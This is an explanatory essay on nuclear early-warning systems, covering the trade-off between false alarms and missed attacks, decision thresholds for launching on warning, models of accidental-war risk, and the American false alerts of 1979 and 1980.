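# False Alarms and Missed Attacks in Nuclear Early Warning

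## How missile warning works and the two ways it can fail

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command centres meant to warn a government of a nuclear attack before the weapons land. The earliest systems were designed to detect aircraft. The United States and Canada finished a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers, according to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). By then the Soviet Union had developed an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and the new stations could not detect it. Missile-warning radars followed in 1961, and satellites in the 1970s.

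A missile warning system can fail in two ways. A false positive, or false alarm, is a report of an attack that is not happening. A false negative, or missed attack, is a failure to detect a real attack or to report it in time for anyone to act. A leader who believes a false alarm may order a nuclear strike on a country that has not attacked, provoking real retaliation. A missed attack can destroy missiles in their silos, bombers on their runways and the people with authority to order a response. An adversary that expects such an attack to succeed has less reason to hold back in a crisis.

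American officials use the phrase "always/never" to mean that nuclear weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire without that order. A missed attack threatens the "always" requirement. The "never" requirement doesn't protect against a false alarm, because an order that a president gives in error is still valid. According to Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a president learns at the first nuclear briefing that no one can countermand a launch order if the alarm turns out to be false.

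### From launch to decision

A ballistic missile burns its motors for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts. While the motors burn, infrared satellites in high orbit can detect the hot plume. The United States now does this with the Space-Based Infrared System. The Space Force retired the last two satellites from the older Defense Support Program, which dated from 1970, in September 2026 (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026).

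After the motors stop, radars track the missile. A radar bounces radio waves off an object, so it can follow a cold warhead, but a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The main American warning radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. Data from both kinds of sensor go to a handful of command posts. The main ones are the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for American nuclear forces; and the Pentagon's command centre. Officers there have to decide whether the signals amount to an attack and, if so, what the targets are.

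In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, described how this would unfold if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States. The times below come from his account.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the plume and sends the data to the command posts |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that missiles threaten North America: none, medium or high |
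| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; the teams confirm an attack and update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity; the Pentagon sends the order out |
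| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

The schedule has no slack, because the last land-based missile leaves its silo as the first warheads arrive. A president who decided in time would save the missiles in silos. The submarines start firing only after the attack has landed, so a fast decision helps them only by getting the order out while the command system still works.

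Blair's timetable leaves about seven minutes for deliberation. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, cites estimates of less than ten. Lewis subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and to launch, and gets two or three minutes at best. The answer depends on how quickly staff reach the president and on whether listening to a briefing counts as deciding. According to a 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision.

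Missiles from submarines near the American coast could arrive in half the time, or roughly fifteen minutes. On Blair's timetable, the president would still be deliberating when they landed. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), which reports Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater's investigation of the American system for the Senate, adds that submarine missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning network and many of the command posts, so the period in which everything still works might be very short. Blair expected that stealthy cruise missiles from Russian submarines would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. Adjusting the satellites could not prevent this kind of missed attack, because a cruise missile does not produce the long, hot plume they are designed to detect.

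### Launching on warning and riding out

Everything in the timetable is tactical warning, the detection of missiles already in flight. Strategic warning is evidence that an attack is being prepared, such as unusual movements of forces or an intercepted order. It usually comes from intelligence services and may arrive days ahead. Some sources define strategic warning more broadly. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, which Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, allows it to arrive only minutes before hostilities, and *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) includes satellites and radars under the term. The distinction still matters because an error in either kind of warning can start a war. Early American planners assumed that strategic warning of a Soviet attack would call for sending the bombers first,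 according to the National Security Archive, and the 1960 war plan included that option.

A government that receives tactical warning can respond in two broad ways. It can launch on warning, which means firing after the sensors indicate an attack but before the attack lands. American texts often call this "launch under attack". Or it can ride out the attack, waiting until it has landed before deciding whether to retaliate. A false alarm can lead to nuclear war if the government launches on warning, but should not if it waits, because no warheads would arrive and the error would become clear.

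How well a country could ride out an attack depends on how much of its nuclear arsenal would survive. An arsenal is secure if enough of it would survive a surprise attack to retaliate, typically because some of it is at sea. It is fragile if a surprise attack might destroy it or cut it off from command. One country can have both kinds of weapon, as the United States does with its missile silos, whose locations are known, and its submarines, whose locations are secret. A state's confidence in its arsenal also matters. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a state has more incentive to strike first if it stops trusting its ability to retaliate. One would therefore expect governments with fragile arsenals to worry more about missed attacks, and those with secure arsenals to worry more about false alarms.

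The United States has kept the option to launch quickly even though it has submarines, and analysts disagree about whether it should. The Congressional Research Service cites critics who point out that the country received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait, that nobody is likely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack under present conditions, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, adds that waiting could leave the country worse off, for instance if the attack would destroy its forces or disable its command system.

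The defenders' point about ambiguous signals is good in quiet times. It is weaker in a crisis, when the option would matter, because an attack no longer seems far-fetched.

### Why sensitivity cuts both ways

Turning up the sensitivity of a smoke alarm lets it detect a smouldering sofa early, but also makes it go off whenever someone makes toast. A lower setting prevents these false alarms, but the sofa may then burn for a good while before the alarm sounds. No setting makes the alarm better at distinguishing toast from fire. That requires different information, such as a carbon monoxide reading from a second detector or a person checking the kitchen.

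Missile warning has the same difficulty because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off infrared light that resembles a missile's. Hart and Goldwater described balancing the need to catch every launch against the need to avoid overwhelming operators with irrelevant reports as "a continuing problem". The system they examined favoured sensitivity, and people had to review many detections in which they found no threat.

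The main remedy is dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines, in the Pentagon's words, as the use of "two independent information sources using different physical principles". These are usually infrared and radar. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one sensor catches 95 of every 100 real attacks and wrongly flags 1 of every 100 harmless events. Now add a second, equally accurate sensor and act only when both detect an attack. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both flag the same harmless event is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, but the chance that both catch a real attack is only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 in 100. By itself, then, requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks.

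The second sensor helps because operators can then make each sensor more sensitive, so that it catches 99 attacks in 100 and wrongly flags 5 harmless events in 100. Either sensor alone would now give too many false alarms. But if both must still agree, the pair catches 98 attacks in 100 and gives a false alarm for 1 harmless event in 400. Missed attacks and false alarms are both rarer than with the original single sensor.

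This arithmetic fails if the same event can cause a false alarm in both sensors, so the sensors need to rely on different physics. A natural source of heat that looks like a missile to a satellite gives a radar nothing to track. In October 1979 a rocket body falling out of orbit caused a false missile warning from a radar, but it had no burning motor for an infrared satellite to detect. Independent sensors do not protect against faults in the computers or communications that handle their data, which is where the American alerts of November 1979 and June 1980 began.

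Checking the warning by radar also takes time. In Blair's timetable, radar data arrive between minutes 10 and 15, but the president's briefing begins at minute 9. A president would therefore start to hear about retaliation based on infrared data alone.

### One alarm, four thresholds

An alarm threshold is how strong the evidence must be before a system or a person takes a given step. At least four thresholds lie between a hot spot on a satellite image and a nuclear launch, and a country can set some of them low and others very high.

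The sensor's threshold sets how closely a signal must resemble a missile before the equipment or its operator passes it on. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, as quoted by Hayes, divides warning into detecting an event, assessing whether it is a threat and notifying the command centres. According to the instruction, the rate of mistaken reports is "adjustable" at each step, but the possibility of such reports "can never be eliminated". For warning about shorter-range missiles in war zones, it uses "false report" for a report of something that did not happen and "mission failure" for failing to release a report of a real missile.

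The same document shows how far the balance between false alarms and missed attacks is a choice. Much of the same satellite network is used to warn of missile attacks both in a war zone and on the United States. Commanders in a war zone, who may have only minutes before a short-range missile lands, accept more false reports to get warnings faster, while warning of an attack on the United States is supposed to be unambiguous. Hayes thinks the demand for unambiguous information is unrealistic, since real information usually reaches people in a degraded state. In peacetime, an operator who reports to the war-zone commanders must take two separate actions to release a missile report. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce that to one.

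**The assessor's threshold** is the evidence that officers need before they declare a possible threat to be real. In 1980 American officers had three levels of conference for assessing threats, each involving more senior people. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences on harmless events or changes to the sensors, and another 147 at the same level on detections that might have threatened North America. They moved up to a threat assessment conference, which could bring in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, only four times. They had never called a missile attack conference, the level that includes the president. Sensitive sensors are tolerable because officers later dismiss nearly all of the detections.

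**The precaution threshold** is the point at which commanders take protective steps that they can undo. Bomber crews can run to their aircraft and start the engines, and airborne command posts can take off. Hart and Goldwater defended a low threshold because aircraft have only a few minutes to escape an incoming missile, and starting an engine does not send a bomber to its target. In June 1980, crews started their engines because of false data, then shut them down. Such an error does little harm in peacetime, but it could do more in a crisis if the other side noticed the activity and mistook it for the beginning of an attack.

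**The launch threshold** belongs to the president alone. It should be far higher than the other three because a launch is quick and irreversible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites Blair's estimate that Minuteman missiles would fire two minutes after the order and submarines would fire after fifteen. "Medium" confidence is enough to put the president on the telephone, but it was never meant to be enough to fire.

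The thresholds are easier to keep apart if different people apply them. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of judging whether an attack is under way separate from the job of responding to it, because both would be done under extreme pressure and call for different considerations. Practice seems to have moved in the opposite direction. By Blair's account, Strategic Command has over the years taken a larger part in assessing the signs of attack and notifying the president, and its commander may telephone the president directly. The same commander presents the options for a nuclear strike and recommends one.

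## How the cost of waiting sets the alarm threshold

How sure a leader should be before launching depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, expresses this as a simple rule. The rule is used here to illustrate how potential losses and evidence combine in a decision, not to recommend launching at any level of confidence, and the losses in the examples are invented.

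### The rule

Suppose a warning has arrived and the leader must either launch now or ride out any attack. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, given the warning. Launching when there is no attack causes a loss *F*, which includes the people the missiles kill and the retaliation that follows. Waiting when the attack is real causes a loss *M*, which is whatever the country could have saved by launching early, chiefly the missiles and bombers that the attack destroys before anyone can use them.

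A leader who launches has a 1 − *p* chance of losing *F*. A leader who waits has a *p* chance of losing *M*. Launching has the lower expected loss only if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The economist Schelling (1980) gives an equivalent rule in a footnote in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. The rule compares the odds of being attacked with the cost of wrongly attacking divided by the cost of wrongly failing to attack.

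Let *F* be 100. A country with a secure arsenal loses little by waiting, because its submarines would survive an attack, so its *M* might be 5. Its leader should launch only if *p* is above 100/105, or about 0.95. For a country with a fragile arsenal, *M* might be 60, and the required probability falls to 100/160, or about 0.63.

The probability *p* depends on both the sensor signal and the prior probability, meaning how likely an attack was thought to be before the signal arrived. The same signal should therefore worry a leader more if an attack already seemed likely. The strength of the signal is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is if an attack is under way than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the prior odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. Launching therefore requires a likelihood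 ratio greater than *F*/*M* times the prior odds against an attack.

On a quiet day the prior probability of an attack might be 1 in 10,000, so the odds against one are 9,999 to 1. For the secure arsenal *F*/*M* is 20, so the signal has to be about 200,000 times more likely during an attack than without one. The table gives the likelihood ratio that each country needs on a quiet day and in a crisis.

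| | Quiet day (prior 1 in 10,000) | Crisis (prior 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure arsenal (*M* = 5) | about 200,000 | about 1,980 |
| Fragile arsenal (*M* = 60) | about 16,700 | about 165 |

In this example, a fragile arsenal cuts the evidence needed to launch by a factor of 12, while a crisis cuts it by a factor of about 100. A country with a secure arsenal in a crisis would therefore launch on weaker evidence than a country with a fragile arsenal on a quiet day. This result depends on the invented priors. If a crisis made an attack only ten times more likely, fragility would matter slightly more than the crisis. The two are also hard to separate in practice, because a fragile arsenal is a more tempting target, which gives its owner more reason to expect an attack.

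### What two sensors can show

The hypothetical sensor described earlier catches 95% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, so an alarm from it has a likelihood ratio of 95. That is lower than any figure in the table.

An accurate sensor can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm. If 100 out of a million events are attacks, a sensor that catches 95 of them might also flag about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless events, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. The share of events that are attacks is called the base rate, and people who look only at a sensor's accuracy tend to forget it.

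Requiring a second, equally accurate sensor to agree reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Officers could instead act when either sensor reports an attack. They would then miss an attack only when both sensors missed it. If the sensors' errors are independent, officers would miss 0.25% of attacks and react to 1.99% of harmless events.

Now suppose that 1 in 10 of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the other, such as a fault in a computer that handles data from both. Each sensor is as accurate as before, but both now give a false alarm on about 0.11% of harmless events instead of 0.01%, roughly eleven times as often.

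| When officers act | Attacks missed | Harmless events flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance the attack is real, quiet day | Chance the attack is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% | 95 | 1% | 49% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.25% | 1.99% | 50 | 0.5% | 34% |
| Both sensors, independent errors | 9.75% | 0.01% | 9,025 | 47% | 99% |
| Both sensors, some shared errors | 9.75% | 0.11% | 835 | 8% | 89% |

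On a quiet day, none of these alarms would justify a launch by either country. In a crisis, agreement between two fully independent sensors would satisfy the rule for both. Fragility changes the decision only in the bottom right-hand corner, where the evidence is good but imperfect, and 89% is enough for the fragile arsenal but not for the secure one.

Adding more sensors does not solve the problem of shared errors. If one harmless event in 1,000 triggers every sensor at once, even a hundred sensors will all give a false alarm for at least one harmless event in 1,000. An official who assumed that the sensors erred independently would also overestimate the strength of the evidence. In the crisis example, the official would put the chance that the alarm was false at about 1 in 90, when it was about 1 in 10.

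American practice has treated the prior as something like another sensor. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. Equal weighting is roughly consistent with the invented figures, in which a crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 100 and a single sensor multiplies them by 95. But with those figures, any two positive signs give only about an even chance that the attack is real, well short of what the rule for launching requires.

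Intelligence is also unlikely to be independent of the sensors in a crisis. An officer who expects an attack may read an ambiguous signal as evidence of one. According to Blair, when nuclear tensions were high, NORAD regarded the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Officers could then have mistaken an ordinary breakdown for a second signal confirming the attack they feared.

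### When launching early saves nothing

The loss *M* covers only what an early launch would save. Retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight, so the deaths they cause do not count towards *M* unless a quick launch would destroy weapons the attacker has held back. If the attack is a single missile, or one fired by accident, a full-scale response could make things far worse than waiting would. In that case *M* is negative and no level of certainty justifies launching.

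A country that cannot launch in time has an *M* of zero, however fragile its arsenal, so fragility lowers the launch threshold only for a country that can launch quickly. According to *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010), the Soviet Union did not demonstrate that it could launch an ICBM on tactical warning until 1982. A country with slow, fragile missiles has more to gain from strategic warning, which might arrive early enough to be useful.

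Waiting also does no harm until the last moment at which the missiles could still be launched, so a leader can use that time to see whether radar confirms the satellite's report. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) estimated that a president who waited for both kinds of sensor would still have at least 13 minutes to decide during an ICBM attack. That assumed officers could get through each of their conferences in a minute or two. In an attack by submarines near the coast, the president would have at most two and a half minutes, and possibly none. The rule, which allows only launching or riding out the attack, is therefore much more realistic for submarine missiles than for ICBMs.

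A more basic objection is that *F* is too large for the difference between the arsenals to matter. A mistaken launch could kill hundreds of millions of people, and saving some missiles looks trivial by comparison. If *F* is 10,000 instead of 100, the required probability rises to 0.9995 for the secure arsenal and 0.994 for the fragile one. Even two independent sensors in a crisis leave a chance of about 1 in 90 that the alarm is false, which puts the probability of a real attack below both thresholds, so both countries should wait.

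The objection holds at that value of *F*, but not at every large value. With the same two sensors in the same crisis, the secure country should wait if *F* is above about 460, while the fragile country should wait only if *F* is above about 5,500. Between those figures, whether a country should launch depends on its fragility. The claim that *M* never matters requires a mistaken launch to be at least 90 times worse than losing the chance to launch. Many people would accept that, but a government that thinks its whole deterrent is at stake may not.

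Governments' past actions do not settle how they weigh the two losses. The United States has kept the ability to launch quickly, but that does not prove its leaders would ever use it. Ford says that American officials have refused to rule out launching on warning because they think the ambiguity complicates Russian planning, and an option can have that effect even if no president would take it. Schelling says that a government planning in advance cannot reduce the danger of acting on a false alarm below a certain level without creating other dangers that outweigh it. For instance, a surprise attack might be more attractive against a country known to be incapable of responding quickly.

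The objection also applies only to launching. Starting bomber engines does very little harm if the alarm is false. If *F* for that step is 0.1, the secure country needs a likelihood ratio of 200 on a quiet day, while the fragile one needs only 17. A warning from a single sensor, with a likelihood ratio of 95, would therefore lead the fragile country to send crews to their aircraft, but not the secure one. The security of a country's arsenal may have its clearest effect on precautions like this.

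In a crisis, however, precautions become more dangerous if the other side can detect them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) concluded that making countries less likely to ready their nuclear forces for launch could do much to reduce the danger of all-out war, and that this area is generally neglected. If readying the bombers makes the other side more likely to attack, that added danger belongs in *F*, and the threshold for precautions should rise, even though a crisis is when commanders most want to lower it.

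### How one side's fear raises the other's

The prior, treated so far as a fixed number, depends partly on what the other side is likely to do, and the other side faces the same decision. Schelling opened his analysis of this problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

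Schelling showed that two countries' fears of a surprise attack need not build on each other. In his first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attacks 0. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for each, a country that chooses to hold back has an expected payoff of 0.64, compared with 0.4 for one that chooses to attack. Both hold back, and because each can see that the other has no reason to attack, their fears add nothing to the original 20%. If the chance is 80%, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack at once. In this example, fear adds nothing to the danger when the chance is below 50% and makes attack certain when it is above 50%.

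An imperfect warning system produces the gradual build-up that the first model lacks. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will reasonably accept weaker evidence of one. It will then miss fewer attacks but be more likely to launch on a false alarm. This added danger gives its rival reason to lower its own threshold. Schelling called such a system the "rational, mechanical counterpart" of the nervousness that two armed people feel when they meet in the dark.

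A simplified version shows how the effect can grow. Suppose each country starts with a 1% chance of launching by mistake in a given period, and adds half the chance it sees of its rival launching. Both chances rise until they settle at 2%. If each country adds nine-tenths of its rival's chance instead, they settle at 10%. If each adds all of it, they never settle. In Schelling's own equations, whether the process stops also depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

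He found one exception. A country might become more cautious when a rival's warning system improves, because the rival is then harder to surprise, so a mistaken attack on it would have worse consequences.

Both sides would be safer if they raised their thresholds together. In the model, two identical countries that had to agree on identical warning systems would do best to have none, provided that peace was worth more to them than a successful surprise attack. But such a bargain would be almost impossible to enforce, because an inspector can count radars but cannot see how long a government will wait to be sure. Schelling thought countries might have to change things that others could observe, for example by making their own forces less capable of a surprise attack. He also warned that better warning technology does not always help, because its owner may adjust it in a way that makes false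 alarms more common.

Among other simplifications, the model treats a launch caused by a false alarm as equivalent to a planned surprise attack, although a hurried response might do less damage. It also starts by assuming that each country can see how its rival has set its warning system, but Schelling reached the same equilibrium when each side knew only what the other's technology could do and had to guess the setting.

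Another way to break the cycle is to make waiting less dangerous. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, took this approach. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958) argues that a nuclear force deters an attack only if it can strike back after absorbing one, and that the size of the force before the attack matters much less than what would be left. In the rule, protecting missiles and bombers reduces *M* and so raises the threshold for launching. It also makes a surprise attack less rewarding, which gives the other side less reason to try one and lowers the prior.

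Launching on warning looks like a cheaper way to protect missiles, since it requires no stronger silos or new submarines. Ford reports that when Senator William Fulbright and others promoted it in their campaign against missile defences, Wohlstetter objected that it would "increase the nightmare possibility of nuclear war by mistake". A promise to launch quickly requires almost no spending, whereas protected forces must be funded every year, but it adds the risk that a false alarm will start a war.

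Weapons that survive an attack are not enough if nobody can send them an order. Ford argued in 2010 that the United States needed command and communications systems better able to survive an attack, and that these might give it a credible option of riding one out for the first time in decades. If that is correct, *M* was larger for the United States than its submarines alone would suggest. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, apply the same reasoning to automation and expect the countries most worried about their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automated systems.

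### Estimates of accidental war

Several researchers have estimated how often a false alarm would lead to nuclear war. Their estimates differ widely, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much evidence a leader would require and whether errors are independent.

Marsh's thesis compared two policies, which it calls "launch on warning", where a president may act on one kind of sensor, and "launch under attack", where infrared and radar must agree. The official records for 1977 to 1983 included six threat assessment conferences, which Marsh treated as one false alarm a year. If a president launched at every alarm, the first policy would lead to accidental war after an average of one year. Marsh called this a lower bound on the time before war, because an alarm would have to last long enough to convince the president.

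For the second policy, Marsh assumed that false alarms arrive randomly and independently. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive and launching a response takes at least three, so a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the chance of this is about 0.00005, and the average wait is 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, where the second alarm would have to come within nine minutes, the average wait is about 58,400 years. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident if it required both sensors to agree.

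Some of Marsh's assumptions were cautious, such as counting any two false alarms close together, even if both came from the same kind of sensor. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two kinds of sensor produce false alarms independently. If 1 false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both kinds, the average wait would fall from 19,467 years to about 100. The six conferences give no reason to think such causes are negligible, since some of the conferences began with faults in the computers and communications that handle warning data.

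Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated in *Accidental Nuclear War* that during a long crisis, a country prepared to launch on warning would have about a 50% chance of a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack. Estimates differ partly because they count different events as false alarms. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for including every conference that officers held to evaluate a possible threat. There were between 43 and 255 of those a year, compared with an average of about one threat assessment conference. The risk in a crisis depends on whether officers could still dismiss nearly all of these possible threats before the deadline for launching.

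Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed of these models, which covers launches by either the United States or Russia. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch, and ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. They assumed that both countries require two kinds of sensor in normal times and only one in a crisis. Based on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, they estimated that serious crises most likely occur once every 50 years, each lasting 13 to 30 days. For false alarms, they used the same American records as Marsh and assumed that the Russian system behaves similarly.

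The median estimate was a 0.9% chance each year that one country would launch because of a false alarm, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a warning only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%. Roughly half of the risk in the main version of the model came from crises. In the model, the two countries spent an average of little more than half a day a year in crisis, so each day of crisis was several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. This agrees with the simple rule, in which the prior matters most, but partly because the researchers assumed that leaders would accept weaker evidence in a crisis.

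The least certain input is what a leader would do. Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that accidents do not cause wars unless somebody decides to respond. No leader has ever launched because of a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues had to estimate the chance of a launch without any examples of one. Their method starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the times when a leader did not launch. They knew of only one alarm that had led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate launch, in Russia in 1995. With only that case, the method gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader would launch. That seems far too high for a calm period, and nobody has the data to estimate the chance in a crisis.

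Martin Hellman, who has long argued for applying the risk methods of nuclear engineering to deterrence, put the chance of nuclear war between the two countries at around 1% a year. This appears to support the estimate by Barrett and colleagues, but the two figures are not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman. Hellman's figure also covers all causes of war, while theirs covers only false alarms. A later model by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, includes 14 scenarios for how a war could begin. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman acknowledges that methods developed for reactors and spacecraft are difficult to transfer to deterrence.

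The historical record is too short to choose between these estimates. Ford cites what the political scientist Scott Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls": past false alarms that ended safely may show that the checks work, or that the two countries have been lucky. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war rules out, with 95% confidence, only average risks above 8% a year.

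## The United States, 1979 and 1980: false alerts in a country with a secure arsenal

American records from 1979 and 1980 show in unusual detail how such checks work. The country's submarines made its arsenal secure, so one would expect its officers to fear a false alarm more than a missed attack. They behaved that way about launching weapons, and no alarm led them to bring in the president. But Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had bomber crews start their engines on very weak evidence, because it feared a false alarm less than an attack that caught the bombers on the ground.

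### How officers filtered the warnings

The lowest level of conference, the missile display conference, was a discussion among duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater reported 1,544 of these conferences on routine matters in 1979 and 78 on possible threats to North America. For the first half of 1980 they reported 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Routine conferences rose from about four a day to about twelve, and the senators did not explain why.

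Officers escalated four alarms to a threat assessment conference. Two began with sensors, and the other two began with errors in the computers and communications that handled the warning data.

Officers had much less practice with computer and communications errors. NORAD officials thought these errors happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

### A radar in Oregon and missiles from the Kuril Islands

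At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon had reported a submarine-launched missile. As Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, the radar indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast.

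The rules then required the duty officer to call in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it, but no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Odom added that Brzezinski and Carter could have joined the call instantly, but would have had only uncertain data. Waiting to see whether anything landed risked little because the missile appeared to be heading into the sea, but it would have been a terrible way to check a missile heading for Washington.

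Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979) was less sure in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, written two days after the alarm. Investigators had found no malfunction, a falling Soviet object now seemed "less probable", and the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. The senators wrote a year later and may have had better information, but the cause is less certain than their one-line entry implies.

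The order in which sensors report is also evidence of whether an attack is real. In June 1978 a computer error at the PARCS radar led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, thought an attack had been very unlikely from the beginning, because PARCS was one of the last sensors that would detect one and earlier sensors should already have reported it.

The alarm of March 1980 began when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. NORAD's computers calculated that one of them might land anywhere in an area, called a "threat fan", that covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness two minutes before a threat assessment conference was held, and the president's emergency command aircraft started rolling as the conference began. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat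 Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

This alarm came from an error about where a real missile was going, which officers could correct only by tracking the missile for longer. Requiring infrared and radar to agree would not have prevented the alarm, since both can detect a real missile.

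### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Because it looked realistic, officers could not dismiss it on appearance alone and had to compare it with the sensor data.

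In a secret memo to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown described how officers at SAC and the Pentagon compared NORAD's display with data from the sensors. Within sixty seconds, they had noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were working too, and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the display. The officers could check this because some sensors sent data straight to them as well as to NORAD. Brown wrote that they had conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes and saw no need for a missile attack conference.

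Accounts disagree about what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. According to Brown's memo, however, no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces received orders to increase their alert. Fighters did take off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he admitted in the memo that "mistakes were made" and wrote it much closer to the events, so it is the better evidence about the bombers.

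Brown's timing of under six minutes for a conclusive all-clear is harder to accept. According to a headline in a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles that an "attack was underway". The headline also conflicts with what NORAD officers told Senator Hart, that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

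Investigators never confirmed newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. After the alarm, it built a test facility away from its headquarters. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, expected the facility to keep test data out of the live system (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981).

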